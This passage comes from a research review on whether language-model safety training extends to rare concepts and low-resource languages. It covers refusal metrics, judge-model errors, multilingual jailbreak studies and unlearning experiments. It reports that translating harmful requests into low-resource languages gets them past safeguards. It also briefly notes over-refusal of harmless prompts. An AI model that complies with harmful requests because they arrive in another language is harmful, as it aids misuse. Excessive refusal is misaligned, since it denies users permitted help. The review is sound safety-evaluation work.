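| B | 10% | 10% | 90% | 45% |
| C | 10% | 5% | 90% | 45% |

For model A, the rate of usable answers to harmful prompts rises by 15 points from common to rare items, while the rate for harmless prompts does not change. The difference between these two changes is 15 points, all of which is a safety gap.

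Model B looks equally safe on frequent and rare items if the tester examines only harmful prompts. But it can answer only half as many harmless questions about rare items as about frequent ones. If its safety training worked equally well for rare items, its rate of harmful answers should also have halved, to 5%. The rate stayed at 10%, so there is a safety gap, hidden because the model knows less about rare items. From frequent to rare items, the harmful-prompt answer rate changes by 0 points and the harmless-prompt rate by −45, so the difference of differences is 0 − (−45) = 45 points.

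Model C shows the limits of subtraction. Its difference of differences is −5 − (−45) = 40 points, which looks like a large safety gap. Yet harmful and harmless answers both halved, as they would if the model simply knew less about rare items. The harmful rate started at 10% and could not have fallen by 45 points. When rates are this far apart, it is better to compare ratios. With *h* for the share of harmful prompts that get a usable answer and *b* for the share of harmless ones:

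(*h*<sub>rare</sub> / *h*<sub>common</sub>) / (*b*<sub>rare</sub> / *b*<sub>common</sub>)

This is a difference of differences between logarithms. It gives 2.5 for model A, 2 for model B and 1 for model C, and a value above 1 indicates a safety gap. The calculation assumes that each harmless twin is about as hard to answer as the harmful request. Writing a short history of gamalost takes less detailed knowledge than writing a recipe, so a tester might instead ask for step-by-step instructions on storing and serving it.

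Nawal and colleagues provide a real example. They tested four commercial models that had to decide whether to fetch a web page before they could read it. The models fetched pages for about 95% of harmless requests in both English and Igbo. For harmful requests, the rate rose from 39.1% in English to 73.3% in Igbo, so the gap between the two rates shrank from 56.5 to 22.0 points. The difference of differences is 34.5 points, and subtracting is reasonable here because the harmless rate hardly changed. The result does not show why the models were less selective in Igbo. Fetching a page takes little understanding of the language, and some models may not have recognized that the requests were harmful.

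Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, argue more broadly for measuring capability and safety together. They fine-tuned four small models on five harmless English datasets, four of which had checkable answers, such as solutions to school mathematics problems. After each round of training, they measured the model's accuracy on the task and the harmfulness of its answers to 1,840 unsafe prompts. They also measured the perplexity of its text, which is high when another model, here GPT-2, assigns the wording a low probability.

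A judge can also label incoherent answers unsafe, the reverse of the Hausa error, in which the judge treated gibberish as safe. After two Qwen models were trained on multiple-choice science questions, the share of their answers judged harmful rose from 27% to 49% for one and from 7% to 36% for the other. Vishnubhotla and colleagues read the answers and found that many were incoherent. One version of the smaller Qwen model replied to most safety prompts with a single letter, as if they were multiple-choice questions, and the judge, Meta's Llama Guard, labelled many of these letters unsafe.

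A capability measure can also show how much a safety repair reduces a model's performance. The team tested SafeLoRA, a fine-tuning method designed to preserve safe behaviour, on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model learning mathematics. A tester who measured only harmfulness would have chosen the safest version, which reduced harmful answers from 6.9% to 2.5% but lowered accuracy from 68% to 50%. Another version kept almost all of the accuracy and gave harmful answers to 3.2% of the prompts.

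The team recommends always reporting perplexity alongside safety scores. This makes sense for English, but GPT-2 was trained mainly on English text and would probably assign high perplexity to good Hausa, and perhaps to sentences full of unfamiliar names. For rare items, the harmless twins and the knowledge check measure capability better.

### Judges and their errors

The simplest way to label refusals is to search the answers for phrases such as "I cannot help". This is fast and repeatable, but it misses refusals in unexpected words or languages, and it counts an answer that apologizes and then helps as a refusal. A judge model can consider the whole exchange and apply all four labels, but it may also rely on refusal phrases. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found that several guard models, which developers use to screen for harmful content, partly treat refusal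 wording as evidence that an answer is harmless.

Judge models usually agree with people, but not always. For the 23-language study, people checked 600 labels that GPT-4o-mini had assigned in low-resource languages, and they agreed with 92.5%. Of the 45 disagreements, 32 were answers that the judge had wrongly called refusals. These errors do more than add noise, as a short calculation shows. The judge caught 114 of the 127 real refusals (89.8%) and wrongly labelled 32 of the 473 other answers as refusals (6.8%). If it makes both errors equally often on harmful and harmless prompts, then

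measured selectivity = (0.898 − 0.068) × true selectivity

The measured 34.1 points would correspond to a true selectivity of about 41. An inaccurate judge therefore makes a model look less selective than it is. If the judge is less accurate for rare items, it can also create an apparent gap between common and rare items where none exists. For example, if a model's true selectivity were 80 points for both, and the factor in the equation were 0.95 for common items and 0.83 for rare ones, the measured selectivity would be 76 points for common items and about 66 for rare ones.

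It is unclear whether judges are less accurate in rare languages. In the same audit, agreement ranged from 97% in Swahili to 88% in Burmese. Zhang and colleagues measured agreement between people and GPT-5.2 using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, and found a perfect 1.0 for Swahili and about 0.73 for Chinese. But they had only 30 answers per language and used machine translation for most languages.

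Model judges disagree with one another more in some rare languages. When the 23-language study replaced GPT-4o-mini with Qwen3Guard as the judge, the Qwen model's measured false refusal rate rose by about 1 point in high-resource languages and 12 points in four low-resource ones. Few studies check for this. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) found 650 papers that mention model judges, of which 33 used them in multilingual or low-resource settings. Most of those 33 relied on a single judge.

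A judge can also miss harm when it doesn't know the concept in question. Lemofouet and colleagues asked their models about dahu, a Hausa food made from millet. One fine-tuned model replied in fluent Hausa that dahu was an organization that looks after animals, and Gemini rated the answer helpful and high in quality. A judge that misses a wrong answer about an unfamiliar food could also miss a dangerous answer about an unfamiliar substance, or a slur against a small ethnic group. The test would then undercount harmful answers mainly for rare concepts, making safety training appear to generalize better than it does.

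Direct evidence for this error is thin, but judges do struggle with less familiar subjects. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) compared six judges and found them fairly consistent on overt violence but unreliable on advice in regulated fields such as finance. Outside safety, *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) reports that a model's grades for answers to a Polish legal exam differed substantially from the expert examiners' grades. Neither study varied how rare the concepts were.

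Giving the judge a short description of each rare item and of what would make an answer harmful may only partly help. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judges and found that they could learn from new information but seldom changed a verdict when the information conflicted with their existing concept of safety. People who know the rare items should therefore check a sample of the answers, including many that the judge labelled safe.

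### More than one answer per prompt

A model usually picks each token partly at random, so it may refuse a request once and comply the next time. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave four models 876 harmful prompts, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures (temperature controls how random the token choice is). Depending on the model, 18–28% of prompts received different labels across the 20 answers, although noise in the judge caused some of the differences. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer's label matched the majority label 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1.

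Suppose a model gives harmful help 5% of the time when asked about a particular chemical. Sampling one answer will miss the problem 95% of the time, and sampling ten will still miss it 60% of the time (0.95<sup>10</sup>). Zhang and colleagues showed the effect of this sampling noise with simulated data in which a single factor determined how safe each model was. The main pattern their analysis found explained 24% of the variation with one answer per prompt and 73% with ten.

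Larsen recommends one answer per prompt at temperature 0, three at low temperatures, and ten when combining results across temperatures. The number needed also depends on what the tester wants to learn. One answer per prompt still gives an unbiased average, so it is enough to compare common and rare items across many concepts. Repeated answers matter most for conclusions about a particular concept.

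Tests should use the same sampling temperature users will get. In Larsen's tests, models complied with harmful requests least often at temperature 1, and he suggests this may be because their answers were less coherent.

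## Testing across languages

Most of the evidence on whether safety training reaches rare inputs comes from tests across languages. Translating a set of harmful prompts into Swahili is easier than finding obscure concepts exactly as dangerous as famous ones. But a language's resource tier is only a proxy for its pretraining frequency. Languages with little pretraining text also tend to have few safety examples, so a safety gap between languages does not show which shortage caused it.

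### The early findings

Translating harmful requests was enough to get them past the safeguards of GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model in 2023. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) tested the model with these requests in English and in translation. GPT-4 complied with fewer than 1% of them in English, but 79% succeeded in at least one low-resource language, compared with less than 15% for high-resource languages. It knew the low-resource languages well enough to give harmful answers.

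For *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built MultiJail, a dataset that later studies reuse and that contains 315 harmful prompts in each of ten languages. They also considered people who write in their own language without meaning to attack the model. For these users, ChatGPT's rate of unsafe answers depended on the combination of language and topic, and was notably high for Bengali questions about weapons and Thai questions about substance abuse.

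*All Languages Matter* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a larger dataset, XSafety. All four models tested were much less safe outside English and did worst in Bengali, Hindi and Japanese. The paper describes all three languages as very low-resource in the models' pretraining data, but Japanese makes up well over 1% of Common Crawl, which would make it high-resource under the thresholds given earlier.

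More training did not necessarily close the gap. Zhang and colleagues cite 2024 work by Shen and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning often improved behaviour more in high-resource languages than in lower-resource ones. Together, these results suggested that models became less safe as languages became rarer. Later tests support this pattern for some models and contradict it for others.

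### Separating the causes of an unsafe answer

A model may fail on a prompt because it is unsafe in general, because the prompt is hard, or because something went wrong in a particular language. A failure rate does not distinguish these causes. Zhang and colleagues at Stanford University separated them with item response theory, a method from exam design that uses a single set of answer sheets to estimate both each student's ability and each question's difficulty. Here the models are the students and the prompts are the questions.

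The group gave MultiJail's 3,150 prompts to 61 model configurations and collected ten answers to each, about 1.9 million in all. The configurations are 16 models from five developers, most of them run at four sampling settings. Most are the developers' faster and cheaper models, such as GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5.2 judged the answers. The probability of a safe answer is:

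P(safe) = *σ*( *α* × [(*θ* + *δ*) − (*β* + *γ* + *τ*)] )

| Term | What it describes | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| *θ* | The model | Its general ability to answer safely |
| *δ* | The model in one language | How much its ability differs from its level in English |
| *β* | The prompt | How hard it is to answer safely in English |
| *γ* | The language | Extra difficulty that applies to every prompt and model |
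| *τ* | The prompt in one language | Any difficulty left over for this prompt in this language |
| *α* | The prompt | How sharply it separates safer models from less safe ones |

The logistic function *σ*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>) turns the result into a probability, with zero becoming 50%. In English, *δ*, *γ* and *τ* are all zero.

In an invented example, a prompt has *α* = 1 and *β* = 0, and a model has *θ* = 2 and *δ* = 0. In English, the model answers safely 88% of the time. If another language adds a difficulty of *γ* = 0.5, the figure falls to 82%. If the prompt also has a gap of *τ* = 2 in that language, it falls to 38%.

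The data alone cannot fully separate *γ* from *τ*. If every prompt were equally harder in Swahili, the method could record this as either one large *γ* or 315 equal values of *τ*. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose 40 anchor prompts that seemed to behave alike in all ten languages and held their *τ* values close to zero. A statistical assumption also pushed most of the other *τ* values towards zero.

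They tested this choice on simulated data where they knew the right answer. It worked well when some prompts were harder in translation and the same number were easier. When half the prompts were harder and none were easier, 60% of the chosen anchors were prompts with a gap, which is worse than picking at random. In simulations closer to the real data, that share was 3% to 27%. The method is probably better at finding individual prompts that stand out than at measuring how hard a language is overall.

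### Models that are least safe in English

For 22 of the 61 configurations, the rate of unsafe answers was highest in English:

| Model family | Unsafe answers, all languages | Configurations least safe in English |
|---|---|---|
| Grok (xAI) | 5.3–28.1% | 16 of 16 |
| DeepSeek | 2.9–3.0% | 4 of 4 |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 2.3–4.4% | 2 of 5 |
| Gemini (Google) | 3.5–11.8% | 0 of 24 |
| GPT (OpenAI) | 4.2–6.6% | 0 of 12 |

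The GPT models mostly behaved as the earlier studies would predict, often with their highest rates of unsafe answers in Swahili or Javanese. Grok showed the opposite pattern, answering 22.0% of English prompts unsafely and 12.3% of Bengali ones across its 16 configurations. Most of the difference came from versions that do not reason before answering, which had rates of 35.4% in English and 18.8% in Bengali, compared with 10.0% and 6.8% for versions that do.

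Misunderstanding the language explains little of this. When the few answers in which Grok misunderstood the language are excluded, its unsafe rate is still 22.3% in English, compared with 12.5% to 16.1% in Javanese, Swahili and Bengali. Zhang and colleagues also read 300 answers from configurations that did worst in English. The English answers complied in detail, while those in low-resource languages were short refusals.

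The count of 22 overstates how widespread the reversal is, because DeepSeek's four configurations are one model at four settings and Grok's 16 are four models. With one configuration per model, six of the 16 models did worst in English. Which models showed the reversal also changed with the prompts. On XSafety, 22 of 53 configurations did worst in English, but eight of these were GPT configurations, and there were eight fewer from Grok than on MultiJail. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the reversal is not peculiar to Grok on MultiJail. It also suggests that the reversal is not a fixed trait of any developer's models.

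Open models show a similar split. Neuwinger and colleagues found that Llama failed most often in English, while OLMo and two Apertus models failed more often in nearly every other language than in English. On HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, OLMo's failure rate rose from 0% in English to 13.7% in translation.

Zhang and colleagues have no explanation for the reversal. MultiJail's prompts were first written in English, so they might work best in English. They consider this unlikely because XSafety, which was built differently, shows the reversal too. But XSafety relies on machine translation, so its prompts could also become less effective in translation. Developers may also differ in how far they train a model to comply. If xAI trained Grok to be more permissive, mainly with English examples, that permissiveness may have transferred poorly to other languages, as the coverage view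 predicts for refusals.

### Prompts that fail in particular languages

The gap term *τ* identifies prompts that are unusually hard in one language. After adjusting for each language's overall effect, 44% of the non-anchor prompts were harder in Javanese than in English, and 34% were harder in Swahili. The share was 17–27% in the other seven languages, including Bengali, although Zhang and colleagues count it as low-resource.

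The group reports that the largest gaps cluster in physical harms, such as theft, property crime and weapons, while more abstract harms, such as discrimination, have smaller gaps. It connects this with earlier evidence that models match physical concepts less well across languages. However, a single prompt about hot-wiring a car accounts for much of the pattern, including seven of the 15 largest gaps. Among the 100 largest gaps, the 18 for theft average 4.0, compared with 2.2 for discrimination. Without those seven, the theft average falls to about 2.1. Weapons still average 2.7, but fraud, which is not a physical harm, averages 2.8.

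In Bengali, the hot-wiring prompt was mistranslated as a question about how to warm a car. In another Bengali prompt, "drugs" became "medicine". If a translation makes a request harmless, a helpful answer is not a safety failure, though the test may count it as one. Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali rated 945 of the translations and found noticeable problems in 106. Even so, translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in *τ*. Bad translations seem to explain a few extreme cases but not most of the gaps.

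Some of the remaining gaps may be cultural. Native speakers reviewed 30 well-translated prompts with very large gaps and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. One Bengali prompt asked for a person's US Social Security number, which has no direct equivalent in some countries. This prompt combines a rare concept with a lower-resource language, so a language test can measure both kinds of rarity at once.

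Models were also less consistent in low-resource languages. For more of the prompts, they refused on some attempts and gave an unsafe answer on others, so a test that samples only one answer per prompt is least reliable in the languages where developers have the least data.

### One dimension of safety, or several

Zhang and colleagues also used their data to test whether safety is one ability or several. They used factor analysis, which looks for hidden variables, called factors, that explain patterns in a table of scores. If models that refuse requests about weapons also tend to refuse requests about fraud and hate speech, one factor can account for most of the differences between models. Each factor has an eigenvalue, which measures how much of the variation it accounts for. The largest eigenvalue was 7.37 times the second largest on MultiJail and 3.31 times the second largest on XSafety.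 They required a ratio above 3 to treat safety as a single dimension, and they call the XSafety result borderline.

The paper concludes that models refuse different kinds of harm mainly through a shared mechanism. Factor analysis can't support that conclusion because it compares models with one another. If some developers did more safety training than others for every kind of harm, their models would score higher on all of them, and a single factor would appear even if each model had a separate mechanism for each kind of harm.

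The method could also miss a weakness on rare concepts. If every model refused 90% of dangerous requests about famous chemicals and 60% of those about obscure ones, the obscure prompts would have a higher *β* in the equation above, and one factor could still describe how the models differ. The eigenvalue ratio can therefore be high even when there is a large gap between common and rare concepts.

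A prediction test gives the shared-mechanism view better support. Zhang and colleagues fitted their equation with one language left out, then predicted which answers in that language would be safe. They measured accuracy as the chance that a safe answer gets a higher predicted probability of being safe than an unsafe one does. The equation scored 0.875, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Models and prompts that lead to unsafe answers in the other languages evidently tend to do so in the omitted one. In a separate test on randomly withheld data, a predictor that used only the language of the prompt scored 0.531, barely better than guessing.

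### Seventy-nine languages

MultiJail covers only nine languages besides English, and several of them have plenty of text. In *Global Security Blind Spots*, Migone (2026) tested ten widely used models in English and 78 low-resource languages. He kept only the cases in which a model had answered safely in English and measured how often its answer to the translated prompt was unsafe. This bypass rate averaged 21.9% to 44.4%, depending on the model.

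Welo Data's *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025) describes what appears to be an earlier stage of the same project. Commercial software translated prompts from public datasets, including MultiJail and HarmBench, and people checked samples. An automated grader then labelled more than 210,000 answers, or about 270 for each model in each language. Migone is Welo Data's vice-president of research and innovation (Welo Data, 2026), and the company sells multilingual evaluation, so it has a commercial interest in finding a gap.

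The risk was concentrated in certain language families, which were broadly the same across the ten models. But Migone warns that the differences between families are confounded with translation quality. Translation software garbles more text in the languages it handles worst, so these languages may look dangerous partly because the prompts were garbled. The models also differed in how their risk varied between families, and these differences persisted under every control he applied. Bad translations are less likely to explain that result, since all the models were tested in the same languages.

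Counting only prompts with a safe English answer removes the requests that already failed in English, but it can also create an apparent gap between languages. Suppose a model answers any prompt unsafely 20% of the time, whatever the language. If the tester keeps only the prompts that got a safe answer in English and then asks them in Yoruba, the bypass rate will be 20%, even though the language made no difference. The tester could check for this by asking the same prompts in English again, because 20% of the new answers would also be unsafe. The distortion is smaller for models that answer a given prompt the same way each time.

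The rankings also depend on how the English condition is applied. Migone applied it in three ways that all estimate the same quantity, without changing any of the answers, and nine of the ten models changed rank. His results are better evidence that translation weakens safeguards in general than that one of these models is safer than another.

### Prompts written for local speakers

Translated prompts may miss the way people write in a language. Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, wrote prompts directly in four West African languages and gave them to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model refused about 90% of harmful requests in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala. Faruna estimates that Yoruba has the most text online of the four. Igala has about two million speakers and is almost absent from language datasets.

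These figures reflect differences in framing and scoring as well as language. The English prompts are blunt requests, while the West African ones place the same intent in folklore, historical drama or the court of a traditional ruler. Faruna says the model also refused most culturally framed requests in English but gives no separate figures for them. The scoring program searched for English phrases such as "I cannot" and counted answers under 20 words as refusals. A longer refusal in Hausa would therefore count as compliance, which is the opposite of the error that gave another model a perfect refusal rate in Hausa.

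The sample is also small. With 14 prompts per language, each prompt changes the refusal rate by seven points, and Yoruba and Igala differ by only about three prompts. Faruna defines a drift score as the share of English refusals lost in another language, 1 − *R*<sub>L</sub>/*R*<sub>EN</sub>, where *R* is the refusal rate. This formula gives 0.61 for Igala, but the published score is 0.55, which is the difference between the two rates (0.90 − 0.35).

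*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) reports a very different result for an earlier model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. The success rate of harmful requests was seven points lower in Yoruba than in English, and the difference between Nigerian Pidgin and English was one point. The newer model could be worse, but the framing and scoring of Faruna's test probably explain some of the contrast.

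The same paper measured comprehension alongside safety in six models. GPT-4o mini complied with 18% of harmful requests in English and 41% in Yoruba. The rate for Aya 101, a multilingual open model, was 35 points lower in Yoruba than in English. The paper attributes this apparent safety to the model's poor comprehension of Yoruba, which scored only 0.28. Poor comprehension does not seem to explain Grok's refusals, so the two reversals have different causes.

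Safety gaps can also appear in answers to questions that a model wouldn't be expected to refuse. In *Lost in Translation* (July 2026), the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organization that campaigns against antisemitism, asked GPT-5, Gemini 3 Fast, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.1 eight questions about antisemitism and the 2026 war with Iran, ten times each in English and Persian. All four models were less likely to name and reject antisemitism in Persian. One question used a derogatory adjective that means "Jewlike". Gemini consistently identified it as antisemitic in English but mostly discussed geopolitics in Persian.

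Some of the differences were in knowledge. ChatGPT gave nearly 300 links in its English answers and none in its Persian ones, and some Persian answers treated the war as hypothetical. ADL separates such gaps from failures to recognize antisemitism. It suggests those failures occur because, although the adjective is common in everyday Persian, Persian text explaining why it is offensive is much scarcer than the English equivalent. A frequency count would miss this, because a concept can be common in a language even when evidence that it is harmful is rare.

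The comparison is qualitative, without scores. ADL's researchers read machine translations of the Persian answers, and a native speaker checked a sample of 20. ADL reports 800 answers, although the design it describes comes to 640. The pattern across all four models is still informative, but it does not show how large the gap is.

### Recent models and widely spoken languages

Some newer commercial models have no measurable gap between languages on standard tests. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) scores the safety of 14 models on 2,680 prompts in four languages, a quarter of them in English. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored 1.00 in English and 1.00 overall. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.65 in English to 0.53 overall. The overall score includes the English prompts, so Gemini's average in the other three languages must be about 0.49. The 12 models that scored below 1.00 dropped by an average of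 only 0.03, and three of them scored slightly higher overall than in English.

The perfect scores indicate that these prompts no longer cause either model to fail in any of the four languages. They do not show how the models would handle harder prompts or rarer languages, and four languages is a small sample compared with Migone's 79.

Other tests find gaps even in common languages. In *RedVox* (2026), eight speech models gave unsafe answers to 5.1% of requests in English and 10.0% in four other languages. Open models accounted for most of the gap. One of them, Voxtral, gave unsafe answers to 28% of requests in Spanish and French, about 15 points more than in English. The proprietary models all had unsafe rates of 3.1% or lower, though nearly 10% of the answers from OpenAI's speech model were safe only because it had misunderstood the request.

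*Lumen-bench* (2026) compares how each of 30 models behaves in different languages on the same tasks, which involve using software tools. Under a neutral prompt, unsafe behaviour was more common in Hindi and Spanish than in English, and the evidence was stronger for Spanish. The paper does not find a consistent gap across all its languages, prompts and checks.

Spanish and French have more text than nearly all other languages, so a lack of pretraining text is an unlikely cause of failures in them. If most safety examples are in English, Spanish and French have high pretraining frequency but relatively low coverage, like the brie in the cheese example. Failures in these languages therefore count somewhat in favour of the coverage view. The evidence would be stronger if the developers had published how many safety examples they used in each language.

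Smaller open models still show a gap between English and other languages. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B gave no unsafe answers to 75 English prompts, but 35 of its 375 answers to the same prompts in five other languages were unsafe. The rates ranged from 6.7% in Tagalog to 10.7% in Swahili and Bengali. The paper contrasts this with the 79% for GPT-4 in 2023 and suggests that two more years of multilingual safety training explain the fall. The two figures are hard to compare, however, because the older one counts a request as successful if it works in any of several languages, and the models and prompts were different. In addition, a model with only one billion parameters judged the answers, and nobody checked its labels against those of native speakers.

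The material a model reads can also be in another language. Nawal and colleagues kept the harmful request in English but translated the web page the model fetched into Chinese, Hindi, Igbo or Swahili. In the commercial models, refusals fell from 49.1% of answers with English pages to 43.2% with translated ones. Another 9.0% of the answers to translated pages mentioned trouble with the language. The drop in refusals is modest, but a test that varies only the language of the user's request would miss it.

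### Why the results differ

The safety gap between languages depends a good deal on the size and age of the model. A weak model may not understand a request in Yoruba, so it can neither knowingly refuse nor help. A stronger one may understand the request well enough to help but still miss the danger, as GPT-4 did in 2023. The best recent models may recognize harm in most widely used languages. If so, the gap would first grow as models improve and then shrink. The results for Aya 101, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.5 fit this pattern, but they come from different tests. A proper check would test successive versions of one model with the same prompts and judge.

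The choice of languages affects the averages. In the 23-language study, most of the drop in refusals came between medium-resource languages (78.9%) and low-resource ones (43.9%). A benchmark of four major languages would miss most of that drop, while Migone's 78 translated languages are all low-resource.

The origin of the prompts can shift results in either direction. English idioms may lose their meaning in translation, which can make a request look harmless or confusing. Well-known English test prompts may also have been included in safety training, so a model could refuse the original because it has seen something very similar. That would widen the gap between English and other languages without making English requests safer in general. Local references can also raise one model's failure rate and lower another's, as the earlier comparison of general and local prompts showed.

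Refusing too much can also hide a gap between languages. In the tests by Neuwinger and colleagues, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B refused 32% to 45% of the harmless prompts. Qwen3.5-27B had a low failure rate on HarmBench and refused fewer harmless prompts, so a model can be safe in many languages without becoming less useful.

Two scoring rules can seem to contradict each other even when applied to the same answers. A model with Grok's unsafe rates, 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali, would fail on 220 of 1,000 prompts in English and 123 in Bengali. The model would be much less safe in English by the method of Zhang and colleagues. But if 60 of the Bengali failures were on prompts it answered safely in English, it would have a bypass rate of 60 out of those 780 safely answered prompts, or 7.7%, by Migone's method, so translation would still defeat some of its safeguards. An attacker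 who could choose between the two languages would succeed on 280 prompts, more than in either language alone.

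## Testing concepts whose frequency has been counted

Comparisons between languages can't separate pretraining frequency from safety coverage. In a few experiments, researchers come closer to separating them by studying single concepts or facts and either counting how often each one appears in the training text or setting that number themselves. Nearly all of this work uses harmless material, such as rivers, fictional people and pictures of feet. Developers don't normally train models to refuse questions about rivers, so earlier safety training is unlikely to interfere with the results. But the findings apply to dangerous concepts only if models learn to refuse harmless and dangerous concepts in the same way.

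### Making a model decline a chosen topic

Vasisht and colleagues built SELECT, a benchmark for comparing methods of making a model abstain, meaning decline to discuss a chosen concept whether or not it is harmful. They took 394 concepts from YAGO, a public database that arranges concepts in a hierarchy, with the Nile under rivers and rivers under bodies of water, for example. GPT-4o wrote 50 questions about each concept, and the team kept 30 per concept for testing.

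The researchers then made six models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, decline one concept at a time. A model that has to decline questions about rivers should also decline questions about the Nile, but it should still answer questions about oceans. The team tried a plain instruction, an instruction with worked examples, supervised fine-tuning, and fine-tuning followed by DPO. It also tried activation steering, which adds a refusal signal to the model's internal activations when a question resembles the target concept. The table averages the results over the models that the team tested with each method:

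| Method | Declined: target concept | Declined: narrower concepts | Answered: broader and sibling concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 74% | 51% | 85% |
| Instruction with examples | 94% | 73% | 75% |
| Activation steering | 87% | 61% | 86% |
| Fine-tuning | 87% | 79% | 69% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 63% | 46% | 85% |

In 16 of the 24 combinations of model and method, the model declined more than 80% of questions about the target. The refusal rate was on average 19 percentage points lower for narrower concepts. The drop was 7 points for fine-tuning alone and 21 to 26 points for the instructions and steering.

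Ignorance seems to explain only part of the drop. A model that doesn't know the Nile is a river can't apply a rule about rivers to it, so the team used the true-or-false knowledge check described earlier to see how often the model lacked such knowledge. It answered the check incorrectly in only about 35% of the failures. In the rest, it classified the concept correctly and still answered questions about it. Ignorance may account for more than 35%, since a model could pass the check by always answering True. Still, this looks like the worrying case from the start of the report, in which a model knows a concept but does not connect it to what it learned about refusing.

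Vasisht and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning extends best to narrower concepts, but the smaller drop after fine-tuning may come partly from better coverage of those concepts in the training questions. Half of the questions used to teach refusal by fine-tuning were about narrower concepts, compared with five of the 20 used for steering, and the plain instruction named only the target. Fine-tuning also made the models decline more questions about sibling concepts such as oceans.

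For most models and methods, the three rates correlated only weakly to moderately with the concepts' counts in Dolma. The correlations were high only for Mistral 7B after fine-tuning and DPO, and the paper does not explain why.

The test could have missed a real effect of frequency. Many abstention rates were close to 100%, which leaves little variation for frequency to explain. Broad concepts also tended to have the highest counts, and models declined them about 7 percentage points less often than narrow ones. This could have cancelled out a tendency to decline frequent concepts more often.

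A more basic limit is that SELECT targets every concept it tests, either by naming it in the instruction or by training on examples about it. In terms of the cheese rule, SELECT compares cheddar with gamalost when the developer's refusals mention both. The weak correlations suggest that a developer who thinks of a rare concept can teach a model to decline it about as reliably as a common one, but they are little evidence of how the model handles a rare concept the developer left out.

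The results for narrower concepts come closer to that situation, but the team compared them with the frequency of the target rather than the frequency of each narrower concept. The data are public, so other researchers could still check whether the models missed obscure rivers more often than famous ones.

SELECT also includes 156 combinations of concepts, such as dumping plastics in rivers. It does not report counts for these, but a combination is usually rarer than its parts. Abstention was only 3.4 points lower on average than for single concepts. Refusing too much was a larger problem, as the fine-tuned models answered 48% of questions about broader and sibling combinations, compared with 69% for single concepts.

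### Removing common and rare knowledge

A model that refuses to discuss rivers still contains information about them. Unlearning aims to remove that information, and frequency has a clearer effect on unlearning than on refusal. Krishnan and colleagues found that rare facts were easier to remove than common ones.

The invented biographies gave details such as a person's university and employer, and some appeared ten times as often as others. By the end of pretraining, the four small models answered about 80% of new questions correctly for both the frequent and the rare people. However, the extra repetition affected how much knowledge remained after unlearning.

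The team compared methods that push the model in different directions. Gradient ascent makes the correct answer less likely, while refusal training makes one fixed reply more likely:

gradient ascent: minimize log *p*(correct answer | question)

refusal training: minimize −log *p*("I don't know" | question)

The team also tried SimNPO. It too lowers the probability of the correct answer, but more weakly as the answer becomes less likely. With both gradient ascent and SimNPO, models of all four sizes kept more of the frequent biographies than of the rare ones. Larger models were better at suppressing the answers while keeping the biographies.

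With refusal training, the models kept the biographies of both groups almost intact. To make a person's real employer less likely, gradient ascent has to weaken whatever connects the person to the employer in the model's parameters. Krishnan and colleagues suggest that this connection is stronger for facts the model has seen more often. Refusal training can succeed without weakening it. The phrase "I don't know" never occurred in the small models' pretraining text, and the team thinks the models memorized it as the reply to such questions. When given the beginning of a biography instead of a question, the models still filled in the employer.

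The team then tried to remove real facts from OLMo-7B. For books and their authors, the median pair occurred 124 times in the low-count group and 21,362 times in the high-count group. OLMo forgot the rare facts faster. It often still answered reworded questions about the common facts, and where it stopped doing so, its score on a true-or-false version stayed at 99% or higher. The team reports the same frequency effect in all the OLMo experiments, including those with refusal training, so the exception may be limited to the small models. OLMo had seen "I don't know" many times in web text, so it had not learned the phrase only as a reply to these questions.

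Some concepts in the low-count groups are not rare in absolute terms. Aruba and its capital, Oranjestad, appear near each other 44,341 times in Dolma but still count as a low-frequency pair. The counts are also inexact. In *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026), infini-gram counts for research papers changed drastically depending on how the title was written in the query. Such errors are unlikely to erase a hundredfold difference between groups, but they could weaken a correlation like the one in SELECT.

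Studies that did not count frequency had similar results. *GONE* (2026) reports that everyday common-sense relations were much harder to remove than specific facts from Wikidata. *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets* (2025) found that gradient ascent affected proper nouns more than common nouns. This evidence is weaker because common sense and common nouns differ from specific facts and names in many ways besides frequency. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) uses a test dataset of less prominent events, such as the Cod Wars between Britain and Iceland, because training text connects famous subjects to so much else.

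### Changing how much of a concept a model sees

Frequent exposure makes facts harder to remove, but it can make a harmful tendency easier to control. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) pretrained a series of one-billion-parameter OLMo models on the same amount of clean web text, plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum with a lot of toxic language. 4chan's share ranged from 0% to 25%, with two models trained at each level.

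Models trained on more of the forum's text produced more toxic text by default, but they were also better at detecting toxicity, and steering their activations away from it worked better. After steering, the least toxic models were those whose training data was about 10% forum text.

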